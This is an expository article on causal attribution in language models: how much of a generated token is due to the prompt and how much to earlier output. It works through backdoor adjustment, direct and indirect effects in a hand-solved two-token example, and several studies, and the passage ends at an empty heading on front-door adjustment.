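# Causal attribution of language-model output to the prompt and to earlier generated text

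## How the prompt and earlier output shape the next token

A large language model writes its reply one small piece, or token, at a time. Each token depends on the prompt, which is the text the model received before it began to write, and on the text it has already written. Causal attribution is the attempt to work out how much of a given piece of output comes from each. The two influences are hard to separate because the prompt also shaped the earlier output.

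One practical use of attribution is finding the source of an error. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, describes a practitioner whose model has put a false statement into a summary, and who needs to know whether it came from the source document or from the model's own preceding words. The answer determines whether the repair starts with a passage of the document or with the way the model generates text. Practitioners usually use saliency scores, which are numbers that represent each input token's importance to an output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines a method of this kind as a function that assigns one score to each part of the input. The score alone does not establish whether changing a high-scoring token would change the output, and establishing that requires a definition of "cause".

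### Writing one token at a time

Tokens are words, parts of words, numbers, symbols, and special markers such as the one that ends a reply. Developers fix the vocabulary of tokens before training. The University of Washington's *Tokenization* slides describe a common method, byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words therefore tend to end up as one token and rare words as several.

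Given some text, the model computes a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example in which the text is *So long and thanks for* and the distribution puts 0.44 on *all*, 0.33 on *the*, 0.15 on *your* and 0.08 on *that*. A sampler draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws *all*, the program appends *all* to the text and runs the model again, and the new distribution puts 0.77 on *the*. If the sampler had drawn *your* instead, the second distribution would have been different.

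The random numbers used to draw each token are the sampling noise, and users can adjust how much they affect the output. A high temperature flattens the distribution, and a temperature near zero concentrates it on the most probable token. Top-k and top-p sampling exclude the least probable tokens. Beckers (2025) points out in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that different settings yield different distributions and therefore amount to different LLMs, so any claim about what caused an output holds for one combination of settings.

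Write x for the prompt and y₁, …, y_T for the tokens of the reply. The probability of the whole reply is then a product with one factor per token:

p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

In the example, the probability that the model continues with *all the* is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The equation by itself carries no causal information. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) notes that the equation follows from the rules of probability and holds for any generative model, whether or not the model produces its tokens in sequence. One could also factor the same probability from the last word to the first. The left-to-right factorization has a causal reading because the program computes the factors in that order and draws each token from its own factor.

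Every generated token thus has two roles in succession. Jurafsky and Martin give the model the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The most probable first token is *Charles*, and at that moment *Charles* is an output. One step later it is part of the input, on the same footing as the words of the question, and it helps to make *Darwin* the most probable next token. Nothing else passes from step to step. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe current models as stateless, with no internal memory beyond the text. (Real systems store intermediate calculations to save time, but the same text would yield the same calculations again.)

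Here, *prefix* means only the tokens the model has already generated, not the prompt. Many writers, including Jurafsky and Martin, use the word for everything that precedes the next token, but attribution needs a narrower term. A "causal" language model is one that predicts each word from the words to its left. The term has nothing to do with causal inference or with whether the model can reason about causes.

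### Structural causal models

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, causal modelling began in the 1920s with the work of the biologist and statistician Sewall Wright. *Causal Inference* (2025) compares structural models with two other frameworks, potential outcomes and causal graphs. Structural models suit language models well because they describe a system as a series of computations.

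The standard example comes from Pearl (2019), in *Causality*. The season affects whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each make the ground wet, and wet ground is slippery. A structural causal model (SCM) turns this story into one equation per variable:

- season = noise₁
- rain = f₂(season, noise₂)
- sprinkler = f₃(season, noise₃)
- wet = f₄(rain, sprinkler, noise₄)
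- slippery = f₅(wet, noise₅)

Each variable is a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which represents everything else that affects it. Morning dew, for instance, would be part of noise₄. The noise terms are independent of one another. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. Pearl represents switching the sprinkler on, written do(sprinkler = on), by replacing the sprinkler's equation with "sprinkler = on" and leaving the other four equations unchanged. This removes the arrow from season to sprinkler in the graph. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running may infer that the season is dry and that it has probably not rained, but someone who has just turned it on can't infer either from the fact that it is running. So P(slippery | sprinkler = on) and P(slippery | do(sprinkler = on)) generally differ.

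In the same garden example, the season is a confounder of the sprinkler and rain because it causes both, so they correlate although neither affects the other. Wetness is a mediator between the sprinkler and slipperiness, since the sprinkler makes the ground slippery only by making it wet. Wetness is also a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it, in this case from the sprinkler and rain. It can be both because a variable has these roles relative to a particular path.

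Conditioning on a collider has the opposite effect to conditioning on a confounder. Within a single season, the sprinkler's state carries no information about rain. But if the ground is wet, learning that the sprinkler is off makes rain more likely, so looking only at wet days makes two unrelated causes correlate. *Probabilistic Causal Models* gives the general rule that conditioning on the middle variable of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) blocks the path between A and C. A collider (A → B ← C) blocks the path unless we condition on it or on anything it causes.

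### The backdoor criterion

Often nobody can intervene, so the effect has to be estimated from observed data. Backdoor paths make this difficult. A backdoor path between a cause X and an outcome Y is a path that begins with an arrow into X. For example, the path sprinkler ← season → rain → wet → slippery makes the sprinkler and slipperiness correlate even if the sprinkler has no effect on slipperiness. Backdoor paths are unrelated to backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model.

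A set of variables Z satisfies the backdoor criterion, in the compact form that Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models*, give, if it blocks every backdoor path from X to Y and contains no descendant of X, that is, nothing that X affects. The effect of the intervention then follows from observed probabilities:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

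The formula takes the probability of y among cases with the chosen x within each group that shares a value of z, then averages these probabilities, weighting each group by how common it is overall. Ordinary conditioning, P(y | x), averages the same probabilities but uses the weights P(z | x). In the garden example, this would give dry seasons too much weight, because the sprinkler runs more often in them. The formula instead weights each season by P(z), its share of the whole year, because switching the sprinkler on does not change the season.

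Adjusting for season satisfies the criterion. So does adjusting for rain, which lies further along the same backdoor path, so an investigator who has rainfall records but no dates can use rain instead. Adjusting for wetness does not satisfy it, because the sprinkler affects wetness. Among days with equally wet ground, slipperiness no longer depends on the sprinkler, so an analyst who adjusted for wetness would wrongly conclude that the sprinkler doesn't make the ground slippery.

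The formula requires a correct graph, measurements of Z, and data in which every value of x being compared occurs in every group. Pearl stresses that it does not require knowing the functions f or the distribution of the noise.

### The graph of prompt, prefix and next token

A causal graph of text generation needs only three variables: the prompt, the prefix (the text generated so far), and the next token. Three arrows connect them. One runs from the prompt to the prefix, because the model wrote the prefix in response to the prompt. Another runs directly from the prompt to the next token, because the model still has the prompt as input when it computes the next-token distribution. The third runs from the prefix to the next token.

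The triangle of prompt, prefix and next token condenses a longer graph. Beckers treats the prompt as the only root variable, meaning the only one without causes inside the model, and treats all earlier tokens as direct causes of each generated token. Chatzi and colleagues add a noise variable for each draw. Grouping the generated tokens before a chosen position into one variable, the prefix, produces the triangle. Sampling noise enters it twice, first in the draws that produced the prefix and then in the draw of the next token. If the outcome is the next-token distribution rather than the token itself, the second source of noise doesn't affect it, and the outcome is a fixed function of prompt and prefix.

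In most sciences, the arrows in a causal graph are hypotheses, and observational data cannot distinguish a chain (A → B → C) from a fork (A ← B → C). An LLM is a program, so the order of its computation fixes the arrows between the prompt, the earlier output and the next token. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) relies on the same fact when it treats a network's internal computation as a causal graph. But the program does not fix where the prompts came from. If something outside the model influences both the prompts and the outcome, a graph of only these three variables omits that influence.

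Now take a model that summarises weather reports. Summaries that open with *Heavy rain* go on to mention flooding more often than summaries that open with *A dry spell*. Part of this may be an effect of the opening words. Part of it would remain whatever the opening words were, because a report that leads the model to write *Heavy rain* is also likely to mention floods. In the graph, the path prefix ← prompt → next token is a backdoor path, and the prompt confounds the effect of the prefix. Adjusting for the prompt blocks it:

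P(next token = t | do(prefix = b)) = Σ_a P(t | prompt = a, prefix = b) P(prompt = a)

Anyone who can run the model can measure the effect more directly by keeping the report, replacing the opening words and reading off the new distribution. Chatzi and colleagues do this after a model generates "blue" as its favourite colour, replacing the word with "purple" in the text fed back into the network. People who have only a log of past generations can use the adjustment formula instead. Both methods still require a choice of prompts to average over, because the same opening words may have a large effect after one report and almost none after another.

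Unlike the prefix, the prompt has no arrow running into it in the triangle, so there is no backdoor path to block, and P(t | do(prompt = a)) equals P(t | prompt = a). The prompt affects a later token both directly and through the prefix, which is a mediator. Replacing the weather report and letting the model write a new opening gives the total effect on that token. Replacing the report but keeping the old opening gives the direct effect. Estimating the total effect therefore requires leaving the prefix free to change, because the prefix is a descendant of the prompt and adjusting for it would be the same mistake as adjusting for wetness.

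Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, divide the model's input into prompt tokens and generated tokens. They observe that a common family of methods scores both, sets the scores of the generated tokens to zero, and adds up the rest. These methods therefore capture only the prompt's direct influence on each token and miss its influence through earlier output. Walker and Ewetz argue that this omission matters most when the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

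The total effect can also be smaller than the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues compared the two for the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. They expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller, partly because later layers compensated for the loss. They studied layers rather than stretches of text, so the result does not directly apply to prompts and prefixes, but it shows that one effect cannot be assumed to approximate the other without a check.

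Finally, the next token is a collider, because the prompt and the prefix both directly affect it. If the practitioner with the false summary collects only summaries that contain the false statement, the investigation has conditioned on the outcome. Among those summaries, source documents that don't support the statement may tend to occur with prefixes that made it likely, even if there is no such pattern across all of the model's output.

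## A two-token model worked by hand

The effects in the triangle of prompt, prefix and next token are easiest to tell apart in a model small enough to solve on paper. The example here is a customer-service model that receives one message and replies with two tokens. The prompt, X, is either a complaint (X = 1) or a neutral note (X = 0), and the two are equally likely. The first token, Y₁, is "Unfortunately" (Y₁ = 1) with probability 0.8 after a complaint and 0.2 after a neutral note. Otherwise it is another opening (Y₁ = 0). The second token, Y₂, is "refund" (Y₂ = 1) or something else (Y₂ = 0), and its probability depends on both the prompt and the first token. When the model writes Y₂, the prefix is Y₁. The last two columns of the table give expected counts per 1,000 replies.

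| Prompt | First token | Probability of "refund" | Replies | Replies with "refund" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral note | Other | 0.1 | 400 | 40 |
| Neutral note | "Unfortunately" | 0.3 | 100 | 30 |
| Complaint | Other | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Complaint | "Unfortunately" | 0.7 | 400 | 280 |

Written as a structural causal model, the example has one equation and one noise term per token. Let U₁ and U₂ be independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1:

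- Y₁ = 1 if U₁ < 0.2 + 0.6X
- Y₂ = 1 if U₂ < 0.1 + 0.4X + 0.2Y₁

Real programs can work similarly. Beckers describes a sampling method in which a generator returns a number between 0 and 1 and the program goes down a fixed list of tokens, adding up their probabilities, until the sum exceeds that number. Other ways of using random noise to pick a token, including the Gumbel-max model in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), yield the same probabilities. The choice of method affects answers about how one particular generation would have gone, but not the averages calculated here.

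### The effect of the first token

Someone with a log of the 1,000 replies might start by comparing the two openings. Of the 500 replies that begin with "Unfortunately", 310 continue with "refund" (0.62), compared with 90 of the other 500 (0.18). The raw contrast is the difference between these proportions, 0.44.

Backdoor adjustment for the prompt, with a weight of 0.5 for each of the two prompts, gives:

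- P(refund | do(Y₁ = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50
- P(refund | do(Y₁ = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30

The effect of the opening is therefore 0.20, less than half the raw contrast. The remaining 0.24 comes from the mix of prompts. Of the replies that begin with "Unfortunately", 80% answer complaints, compared with 20% of the others. A complaint raises the probability of "refund" by 0.4 with either opening, so the difference in mix adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

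Among replies to complaints, "refund" follows "Unfortunately" with probability 0.7 and other openings with probability 0.5, a difference of 0.20. Forcing the opening after a complaint also has an effect of 0.20, so no adjustment is needed. With the prompt fixed, only U₁ decides the opening, and U₁ influences the second token only through the opening, so sampling is in effect a randomised experiment. Confounding appears only when an analyst pools generations from different prompts. Two complaints that differ by a single word count as different prompts.

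*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) treats the two settings separately in its mathematics. Its structural results hold for one fixed prompt, and it introduces a distribution over prompts only for a training objective averaged over many of them. Conditioning and intervening agree for changes to the prompt itself, and Beckers proves that counterfactual probabilities for those changes take the same form too. The result doesn't extend to the prefix once the prompts vary, because the prefix has a cause inside the model.

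### The effect of the prompt

The prompt's total effect needs no adjustment. "Refund" appears in 330 of 500 replies to complaints and 70 of 500 replies to neutral notes, so the total effect is 0.66 − 0.14 = 0.52. The direct effect is the change in the probability of "refund" when the prompt changes from a neutral note to a complaint and the first token stays fixed. That probability rises from 0.3 to 0.7 when the first token is "Unfortunately" and from 0.1 to 0.5 when it is another opening, so the direct effect is 0.40 in both cases.

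The indirect effect, which runs through the prefix, is harder to define. Pearl (2013) points out in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that we cannot isolate this effect by holding a variable constant, because no variable lies on the direct arrow from cause to outcome. He instead leaves the cause at its original value and gives the mediator the values it would have had under the new one. Here the model would still read a neutral note, but its opening would come from the distribution for complaints. The probability of "refund" would then be 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary reply to a neutral note, so the indirect effect is 0.12.

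The direct effect of 0.40 and the indirect effect of 0.12 add up to the total of 0.52. An analyst who wanted the total effect but adjusted for the prefix would report only 0.40 and miss almost a quarter of the total. The 0.40 is still correct as a direct effect, which is sometimes the effect of interest. Pearl cites a US court ruling that defines employment discrimination by whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". That criterion excludes any influence of race on the applicant's qualifications. A company deciding how to handle complaints would more likely need the total effect, because its customers receive whole replies.

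### When prompt and prefix interact

The effects added up because the prompt and the opening contributed separately to the probability of "refund". Suppose instead that "Unfortunately" matters more after a complaint, so the last probability in the table is 0.9 rather than 0.7. A complaint now leads to "refund" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and the total effect rises to 0.68.

The direct effect now depends on the opening. It is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 if the opening is "Unfortunately" and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if it is something else. Each of these is a controlled direct effect, which *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines by setting both the cause and the mediator from outside. Pearl's alternative, the natural direct effect, gives the mediator the value it would have had under the original cause. For a change from a neutral note to a complaint, the two values are weighted by how often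 each opening follows a neutral note, which gives 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44.

The indirect effect is still 0.12, because the replies to neutral notes have not changed. The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.44 + 0.12 = 0.56, which is 0.12 less than the total effect. The remaining 0.12 arises only when the prompt and the opening change together. If the calculation starts from complaints and moves to neutral notes, the direct effect is 0.56 in size and the indirect effect is 0.24. Their sum, 0.80, exceeds the size of the total effect by 0.12.

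Pearl proves that the total effect equals the direct effect in one direction minus the indirect effect in the other. The 0.68 therefore splits into 0.44 + 0.24 or into 0.56 + 0.12. Both splits are arithmetically correct, and the model provides no reason to prefer one. Whether the prompt's direct influence accounts for 65% or 82% of the effect depends on whether the analyst counts the shared 0.12 as indirect or direct.

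In an extreme example from Pearl, a patient takes aspirin only when receiving a certain treatment, and the treatment works only in combination with aspirin. The treatment has no natural direct effect, because that effect is calculated with aspirin held at its untreated level of zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, even though the treatment cures the patient.

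With three generated tokens, an analyst might want to measure the part of the prompt's effect that passes from the first token to the second and then to the third, without the first token's direct influence on the third. Pearl shows that observed probabilities do not determine the effect along such a route, even when all the noise terms are independent. The definition of this effect requires the first token to have its new value in the equation for the second token and its old value in the equation for the third, within the same generation. Next-token probabilities alone therefore do not provide a general way to divide the prompt's effect among all the routes through the prefix.

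### What the calculation takes for granted

An effect is identifiable if the available data determine it under stated assumptions. For direct and indirect effects, *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) sets out Pearl's conditions. The recorded variables must account for every common cause of treatment and outcome, of treatment and mediator, and of mediator and outcome. A fourth condition requires counterfactuals under different treatments to be independent, and Pearl shows that it holds if the noise terms are independent. In text generation, these conditions amount to recording all the inputs and having independent sampling noise. The calculation above also relied on positivity, well-defined interventions and a chosen distribution of prompts.

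The most obvious way to violate the first assumption is to leave something out of the log. An analyst without the prompts could not reduce the raw contrast of 0.44 to 0.20. Deployed systems often add text that users never see, such as a system prompt with the operator's instructions or passages retrieved from a database. If a hidden instruction is the same in every generation, it causes no confounding, but the results apply only to a model with that instruction. If some operators tell the model to apologise and offer refunds while others forbid both, the instruction becomes a common cause of the two tokens. In real logs, the circumstances that led people to write their prompts may create similar problems.

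Undisclosed reasoning is more troublesome because it can confound the analysis of even a single prompt. Some models write out reasoning before the visible reply, and this reasoning can differ between runs. If it ends in some runs with the conclusion that the customer deserves a refund, that conclusion can affect both the opening and the second token. Comparing openings across many replies to the same complaint would then give a confounded estimate of the opening's effect on the second token. Estimates of the prompt's total effect avoid this problem, since the hidden reasoning is one of the routes by which the prompt acts.

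The second assumption, independent sampling noise, fails if the program reuses a random number. Beckers notes that the apparent randomness of a computer's generator comes from details such as the time of execution or a fixed seed. Suppose a faulty program reuses U₁ in place of U₂ in the original example. After a complaint, the opening is "Unfortunately" when the number is below 0.8, and "refund" follows when it is below 0.7. In the log, "refund" would follow 87.5% of the "Unfortunately" openings and none of the others. After a neutral note, the figures would be 100% and zero. Adjusting for the prompt gives an apparent effect of about 0.94, but forcing the opening would still change the probability by only 0.20.

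The same fault distorts the prompt's direct effect. The opening is a collider between the prompt and the shared random number, so the two become correlated among replies with the same opening. A neutral note leads to "Unfortunately" only when the number is below 0.2, and any number that low also produces "refund". Among replies that open with "Unfortunately", complaints would therefore seem to lower the probability of "refund" by 0.125, when their true direct effect is to raise it by 0.40. An analyst can avoid the problem if the log includes the next-token probabilities as well as the sampled tokens, because those probabilities depend only on the text.

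Positivity holds formally for the model itself because the softmax function, which turns the model's scores into probabilities, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero (*CausalFlip*, 2026). Top-k and similar sampling methods, which *CausalFlip* describes as common practice, remove that guarantee. Suppose the "other" opening is always the word *Thanks*, and the program applies top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.8 to the first token. Every complaint would now lead to "Unfortunately" and every neutral note to *Thanks*. In the log, "refund" would have probability 0.7 in one group and 0.1 in the other, and no analysis could divide the difference of 0.6 between prompt and opening.

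Someone with access to the model could still force the missing combinations, but the results would describe the model's behaviour after text that it never produces under its usual settings. Even without truncation, a prefix with a probability of one in a million satisfies positivity, but forcing it tests the model outside its usual range, so the response may be a poor guide to the influence of ordinary prefixes.

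The effect of "Unfortunately" also depends on what replaces it, since "some other opening" covers many words. Suppose that after complaints the other openings are *Sorry* and *Thanks*, equally often, and that "refund" follows *Sorry* with probability 0.7 and *Thanks* with probability 0.3. The average is 0.5, as in the table. "Unfortunately" has no effect compared with *Sorry* and an effect of 0.4 compared with *Thanks*. The figure of 0.20 holds only for this mixture of alternatives. McGrath and colleagues found a similar sensitivity inside a network. When they replaced a layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts, the effect varied substantially with the replacement.

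If the opening is deleted, the model has only the prompt before it, so it generates a first token again instead of a second. In a longer prefix, deleting a token also moves every later token one position earlier, which mixes the effect of removing the token with the effect of changing positions.

The same characters can reach the model as one token or several, so tokenisation adds another choice. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) estimated how including a string in the vocabulary as a single token changes the probability that a trained model gives its characters. Inclusion raised the probability by up to 17 times in small models and by roughly 2.7 times in models with 850 million parameters. The estimates concern how well a model predicts the string, not how the string influences later text, but they are a reason to record exactly which tokens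 an intervention inserts. Lesci and colleagues also warn that tokenising only the beginning of a text can produce different tokens from those at the beginning of the whole text when it is tokenised. An experimenter who cuts a reply in the middle of a word may therefore give the model a token sequence it would not normally encounter.

Finally, computing an average effect by backdoor adjustment requires a distribution of prompts. Beckers can leave the probabilities of prompts unspecified because he considers only what follows from a given prompt. In the original example, the distribution makes no difference, since "Unfortunately" raises the probability of "refund" by 0.2 after either prompt. In the version with interaction, the increase is 0.2 after a neutral note and 0.4 after a complaint, so two companies running the same model could correctly report different average effects. The average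 is 0.30 if the two prompts are equally common and 0.38 if 90% of the messages are complaints.

### Computing an effect and estimating it

Someone who can run the model on any prefix and read its probabilities can compute all these effects exactly. Two runs give the probabilities of the opening after each prompt, four more give the probability of "refund" in each row of the table, and the rest is arithmetic. Most of the assumptions about confounding and noise become unnecessary, because the experimenter sets the inputs and reads the distribution before any token is drawn. The experimenter still has to choose the intervention and the prompts.

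Many commercial services return only text. Beckers notes that users can then approximate the output distribution with repeated runs, which is practical for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but not when very many outputs are possible. If the service doesn't let users write the beginning of the model's reply, they cannot force an opening. They can still send the same complaint many times and compare replies that open differently, because for a fixed prompt, conditioning on an opening gives the same result as forcing it. Any hidden reasoning would invalidate the comparison, and rare openings would require very many runs.

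An estimate from logs alone depends on every assumption and is also subject to chance. In a log of 1,000 replies from the original model, the adjusted effect of 0.20 would have a standard error of about 0.04, mostly because two of the combinations have only 100 replies each. More data would reduce this error but would not correct for a missing prompt or a hidden instruction.

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), the experimenters replaced some of a model's wrong earlier answers with correct ones and some correct ones with wrong ones, then had the model regenerate a later answer. They used the unedited answers as the baseline. The paper treats the results of these edits as causal effects. It reports the relation between response length and correctness only as an association, adjusted for how much of the prefix was correct, because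 the experimenters did not set the length.

### Structural equations from a real language model

The equations of the two-token model were simple enough to write down. In *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, Bynum and Cho (2024) use a real language model to supply the equations. In their sequence-driven structural causal model, the user draws the causal graph and lists the sentences each variable can take as its value. The program then works through the graph from causes to effects. For each variable, it gives the language model only the text of that variable's direct causes, obtains the probability of every permitted sentence, rescales these probabilities to sum to one, and samples a sentence from them.

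In ordinary generation, the user can't choose the arrows in the causal graph. Bynum and Cho remove an arrow by leaving the corresponding text out of the input. An intervention replaces one variable's sentence with a chosen one and otherwise samples as before. The rescaling restricts the model to the listed sentences, so the resulting effects may differ from those in free generation.

Bynum and Cho's introductory example uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to generate data about whether a person goes to the gym or runs outside and whether their marathon time improves. In one graph, the weather influences both, which makes it a confounder. In the other, both influence the weather, which is absurd but makes the weather a collider. Bynum and Cho drew 1,000 observations from each graph. Conditioning on the weather weakened the correlation between exercise and marathon time in the first case and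 strengthened it in the second, as the theory predicts. The data therefore followed the user's graph even where it contradicted common sense.

For a harder test, the researchers built a model with 14 variables describing patients with breast cancer. The cause was the tumour's level of PD-L1, a protein, and the outcome was the choice of therapy. They generated 1,000 datasets with GPT-2 and another 1,000 with Llama-3-8b, and because they controlled the generation, they knew the true effect in each. In one Llama-3-8b dataset, a high level of PD-L1 appeared to lower the outcome when it actually raised it.

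Across the datasets, a regression on PD-L1 alone explained 60% of the variation in the true average effects with GPT-2 and 51% with Llama-3-8b. Bayesian additive regression trees, a flexible method, explained more than 99% with both models when it could use every variable, but only 88% and 85% when Bynum and Cho hid four of them, including the patient's age. Even with every variable, ordinary linear regression explained only 65% on the Llama-3-8b data, and two more elaborate methods failed completely on the GPT-2 data. Adjustment from logs therefore requires both the right variables and a method that can represent the functions involved.

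Bynum and Cho also use their framework to audit language models. In GPT-2, a higher PD-L1 level had no average effect on the probability of one drug regimen, while in Llama-3-8b it always increased that probability. These are effects on what the models write, and they do not show how PD-L1 should affect treatment. The results can depend on wording, so Bynum and Cho wrote ten phrasings of each variable and sampled among them.

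They caution that all the variables share a common ancestor, the language model's training text. Within a single trained model that text is constant, so it cannot make two variables correlate across samples, but it does shape every equation. *CasualSynth* (2026) reports that language models tend to override causal facts given to them in favour of associations learned in training. In its framework, therefore, a conventional structural causal model sets the values, the language model only puts them into words, and a separate program checks the text and sends back corrections.

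## Prompts that were not chosen at random

Real prompts have causes, which the triangle of prompt, prefix and next token leaves out. People who ask about politics may write more formally than people who ask about film stars, and software that rewrites prompts may add an instruction because an earlier version failed. Whether such a cause confounds an analysis depends on what the analyst takes as the treatment. If the treatment is the whole text that the model reads, the cause is not a confounder, because it can affect the output only through that text. But analysts often want the effect of a single feature of the prompt, such as its formality. Other features then vary along with formality, and anything that influenced both formality and those features is a confounder.

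### Headlines and their topics

Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes*, created this kind of confounding on purpose. Their program picks entertainment or politics as the topic of a news headline, with equal probability. It then picks a formal style with probability 0.73 if the topic is politics and 0.27 if it is entertainment, and a relaxed style otherwise. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, generates the headline from a prompt with one sentence requesting the style and another giving the topic. The treatment is the style request alone, so the topic affects both the treatment and the outcome.

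Nobody can subtract one headline from another to get an effect. Wibisono and Wang therefore train two scoring functions, f for requests and g for headlines, each of which turns a text into a number between 0 and 1. The training looks for the pair that maximises

E[ f(A) × ( g(Y) − m(X) ) ]

where A is the request, Y the headline, X the topic, E the average over all records, and m(X) the average headline score for that topic. Subtracting m(X) is the adjustment: a political headline counts as high-scoring only if it scores above the average political headline. Wibisono and Wang prove that the whole expression equals the covariance between the two scores within each topic, averaged over topics.

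The average m(X) changes whenever training updates g, so a regression for m(X) would need refitting at every step. Their estimator instead compares each headline with a weighted average of headlines from records with similar covariates. With only two topics, the plain average for each topic can replace this weighted average. Unlike backdoor adjustment, a within-topic covariance gives extra weight to topics with an even mix of formal and informal requests. Here the mix is equally uneven in both topics, so both methods give the topics the same relative weights.

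In both topics, formal requests and the headlines that followed them had high average scores, while informal requests and their headlines had low ones. Wibisono and Wang show these averages in a chart, and they give figures for a related test with a yes-or-no treatment that made question and exclamation marks more common in a set of sentences but did not affect formality. The learned score averaged about 0.94 for sentences with such a mark and 0.09 for sentences without one, and it barely varied with formality.

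They warn that an analysis that ignores topic may mistake topic for style, but they do not report running one. The probabilities in their design show how this could happen. Of the formal requests, 73% concern politics, compared with 27% of the informal ones. A score that detects political headlines would therefore differ by 0.46 between the two groups, although the style request has no influence on the topic. If the model followed style requests only loosely, so that 70% of formal requests and 30% of informal ones led to a formal headline, a formality detector would differ by only 0.40. An analyst who ignored topic would then choose the politics detector and wrongly conclude that formal requests make headlines more political. Within each topic, the politics detector shows no difference, while the formality detector still shows 0.40. If the model followed style requests almost perfectly, the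 formality detector would show the larger difference even without adjusting for topic.

The experiment meets the conditions for adjustment. Its designers know that topic is the only common cause because they wrote the program that assigns the requests, and both styles occur in both topics. In logs from a real news service, the writer's experience or the urgency of the story could influence both the request and the rest of the prompt, so an analyst would have to record those too. The learned score also has no description of what it measures. Wibisono and Wang interpret such scores by reading high- and low-scoring texts, and they show that a score can include a feature the treatment does not affect, such as politeness, if that feature tends to occur with one the treatment does affect.

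### Edits made by a prompt optimiser

Prompt optimisers are programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt and test whether the new version raises a model's accuracy. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed logs from three optimisers. Their main dataset contains 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from DSPy, and they checked some patterns on another 17,708 pairs from TextGrad and GEPA. The outcome they analysed for each pair is the change in accuracy from the old prompt to the new one on a fixed set of questions.

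GPT-4o scored each prompt from 1 to 10 on 12 features, including clarity, irrelevant or redundant material, and encouragement for the model to monitor its own reasoning. A pair of prompts counts as treated for a feature if the edit raised the score for that feature. In a separate analysis, the treatment is inserting a certain type of phrase, such as "make sure to" or "briefly", which a pattern-matching program detects.

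Gong and Wen adjust for the old prompt's length, number of worked examples and room for improvement, as well as the optimiser, the model, the benchmark, and how far the optimisation had gone before the edit. Few pairs match on all these variables, so Gong and Wen use inverse probability weighting. A statistical model uses the variables to estimate each pair's probability of receiving the edit, and each pair's weight is proportional to one over the probability of the treatment it actually received. In the headline experiment, a request about entertainment has a 0.27 probability of being formal, so a formal one would get a weight of 3.7, while a formal request about politics would get 1.4. After weighting, the two topics count equally among formal requests, as in the backdoor formula. Gong and Wen cap the weights at 10 so that a few improbable edits do not dominate.

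Eleven of the 60 combinations of feature and task type had statistically significant effects when tested individually, and two remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Two of the inserted phrase types were also significant after the correction.

| Edit | Type of task | Difference in accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| More irrelevant or redundant material | Sequential | −0.060 |
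| More encouragement to monitor reasoning | Sequential | +0.062 |
| Inserted instruction such as "make sure to" | Mathematics | −0.103 |
| Inserted demand for brevity or simplicity | Logic | −0.083 |

The largest estimate is fragile because most of it comes from one benchmark, MultiArith, where the unadjusted difference was −0.277 over 64 pairs. On GSM8K, the other mathematics benchmark, it was −0.019 over 14 pairs. Average accuracy on mathematics was already 0.97 before optimisation, so an edit could lower it far more than raise it. The result for redundant material conflicts with a second analysis, in which Gong and Wen used simple text statistics, with word count as the counterpart of redundant material. On sequential tasks, a higher word count went with a gain of 0.097, whereas more redundant material went with a loss, yet they list the two as agreeing.

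The paper's subtitle calls the analysis "causal-inspired", and the paper describes its estimates as adjusted associations for several reasons. An optimiser tends to insert instructions after it has seen a prompt fail, so an inserted instruction may be a sign that the prompt was already performing badly. Prompts that do well survive to later rounds, where they collect more elaborate features. Models differ in how they respond to instructions, and the adjustment only partly captures this. The edits also come in bundles, with 24% of the pairs gaining both a request for step-by-step reasoning and a "make sure to" instruction, so the estimate for one includes some of the effect of the other. Adjustment moved the estimates by 0.018 on average, which shows that the recorded circumstances matter but does not measure the influence of unrecorded ones.

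Anyone with access to the model could settle most of these doubts by inserting one instruction into an existing prompt and running both versions on the same questions. The optimiser's history can't confound that comparison, because the experimenter decides which version gets the instruction.

### Front-door adjustment

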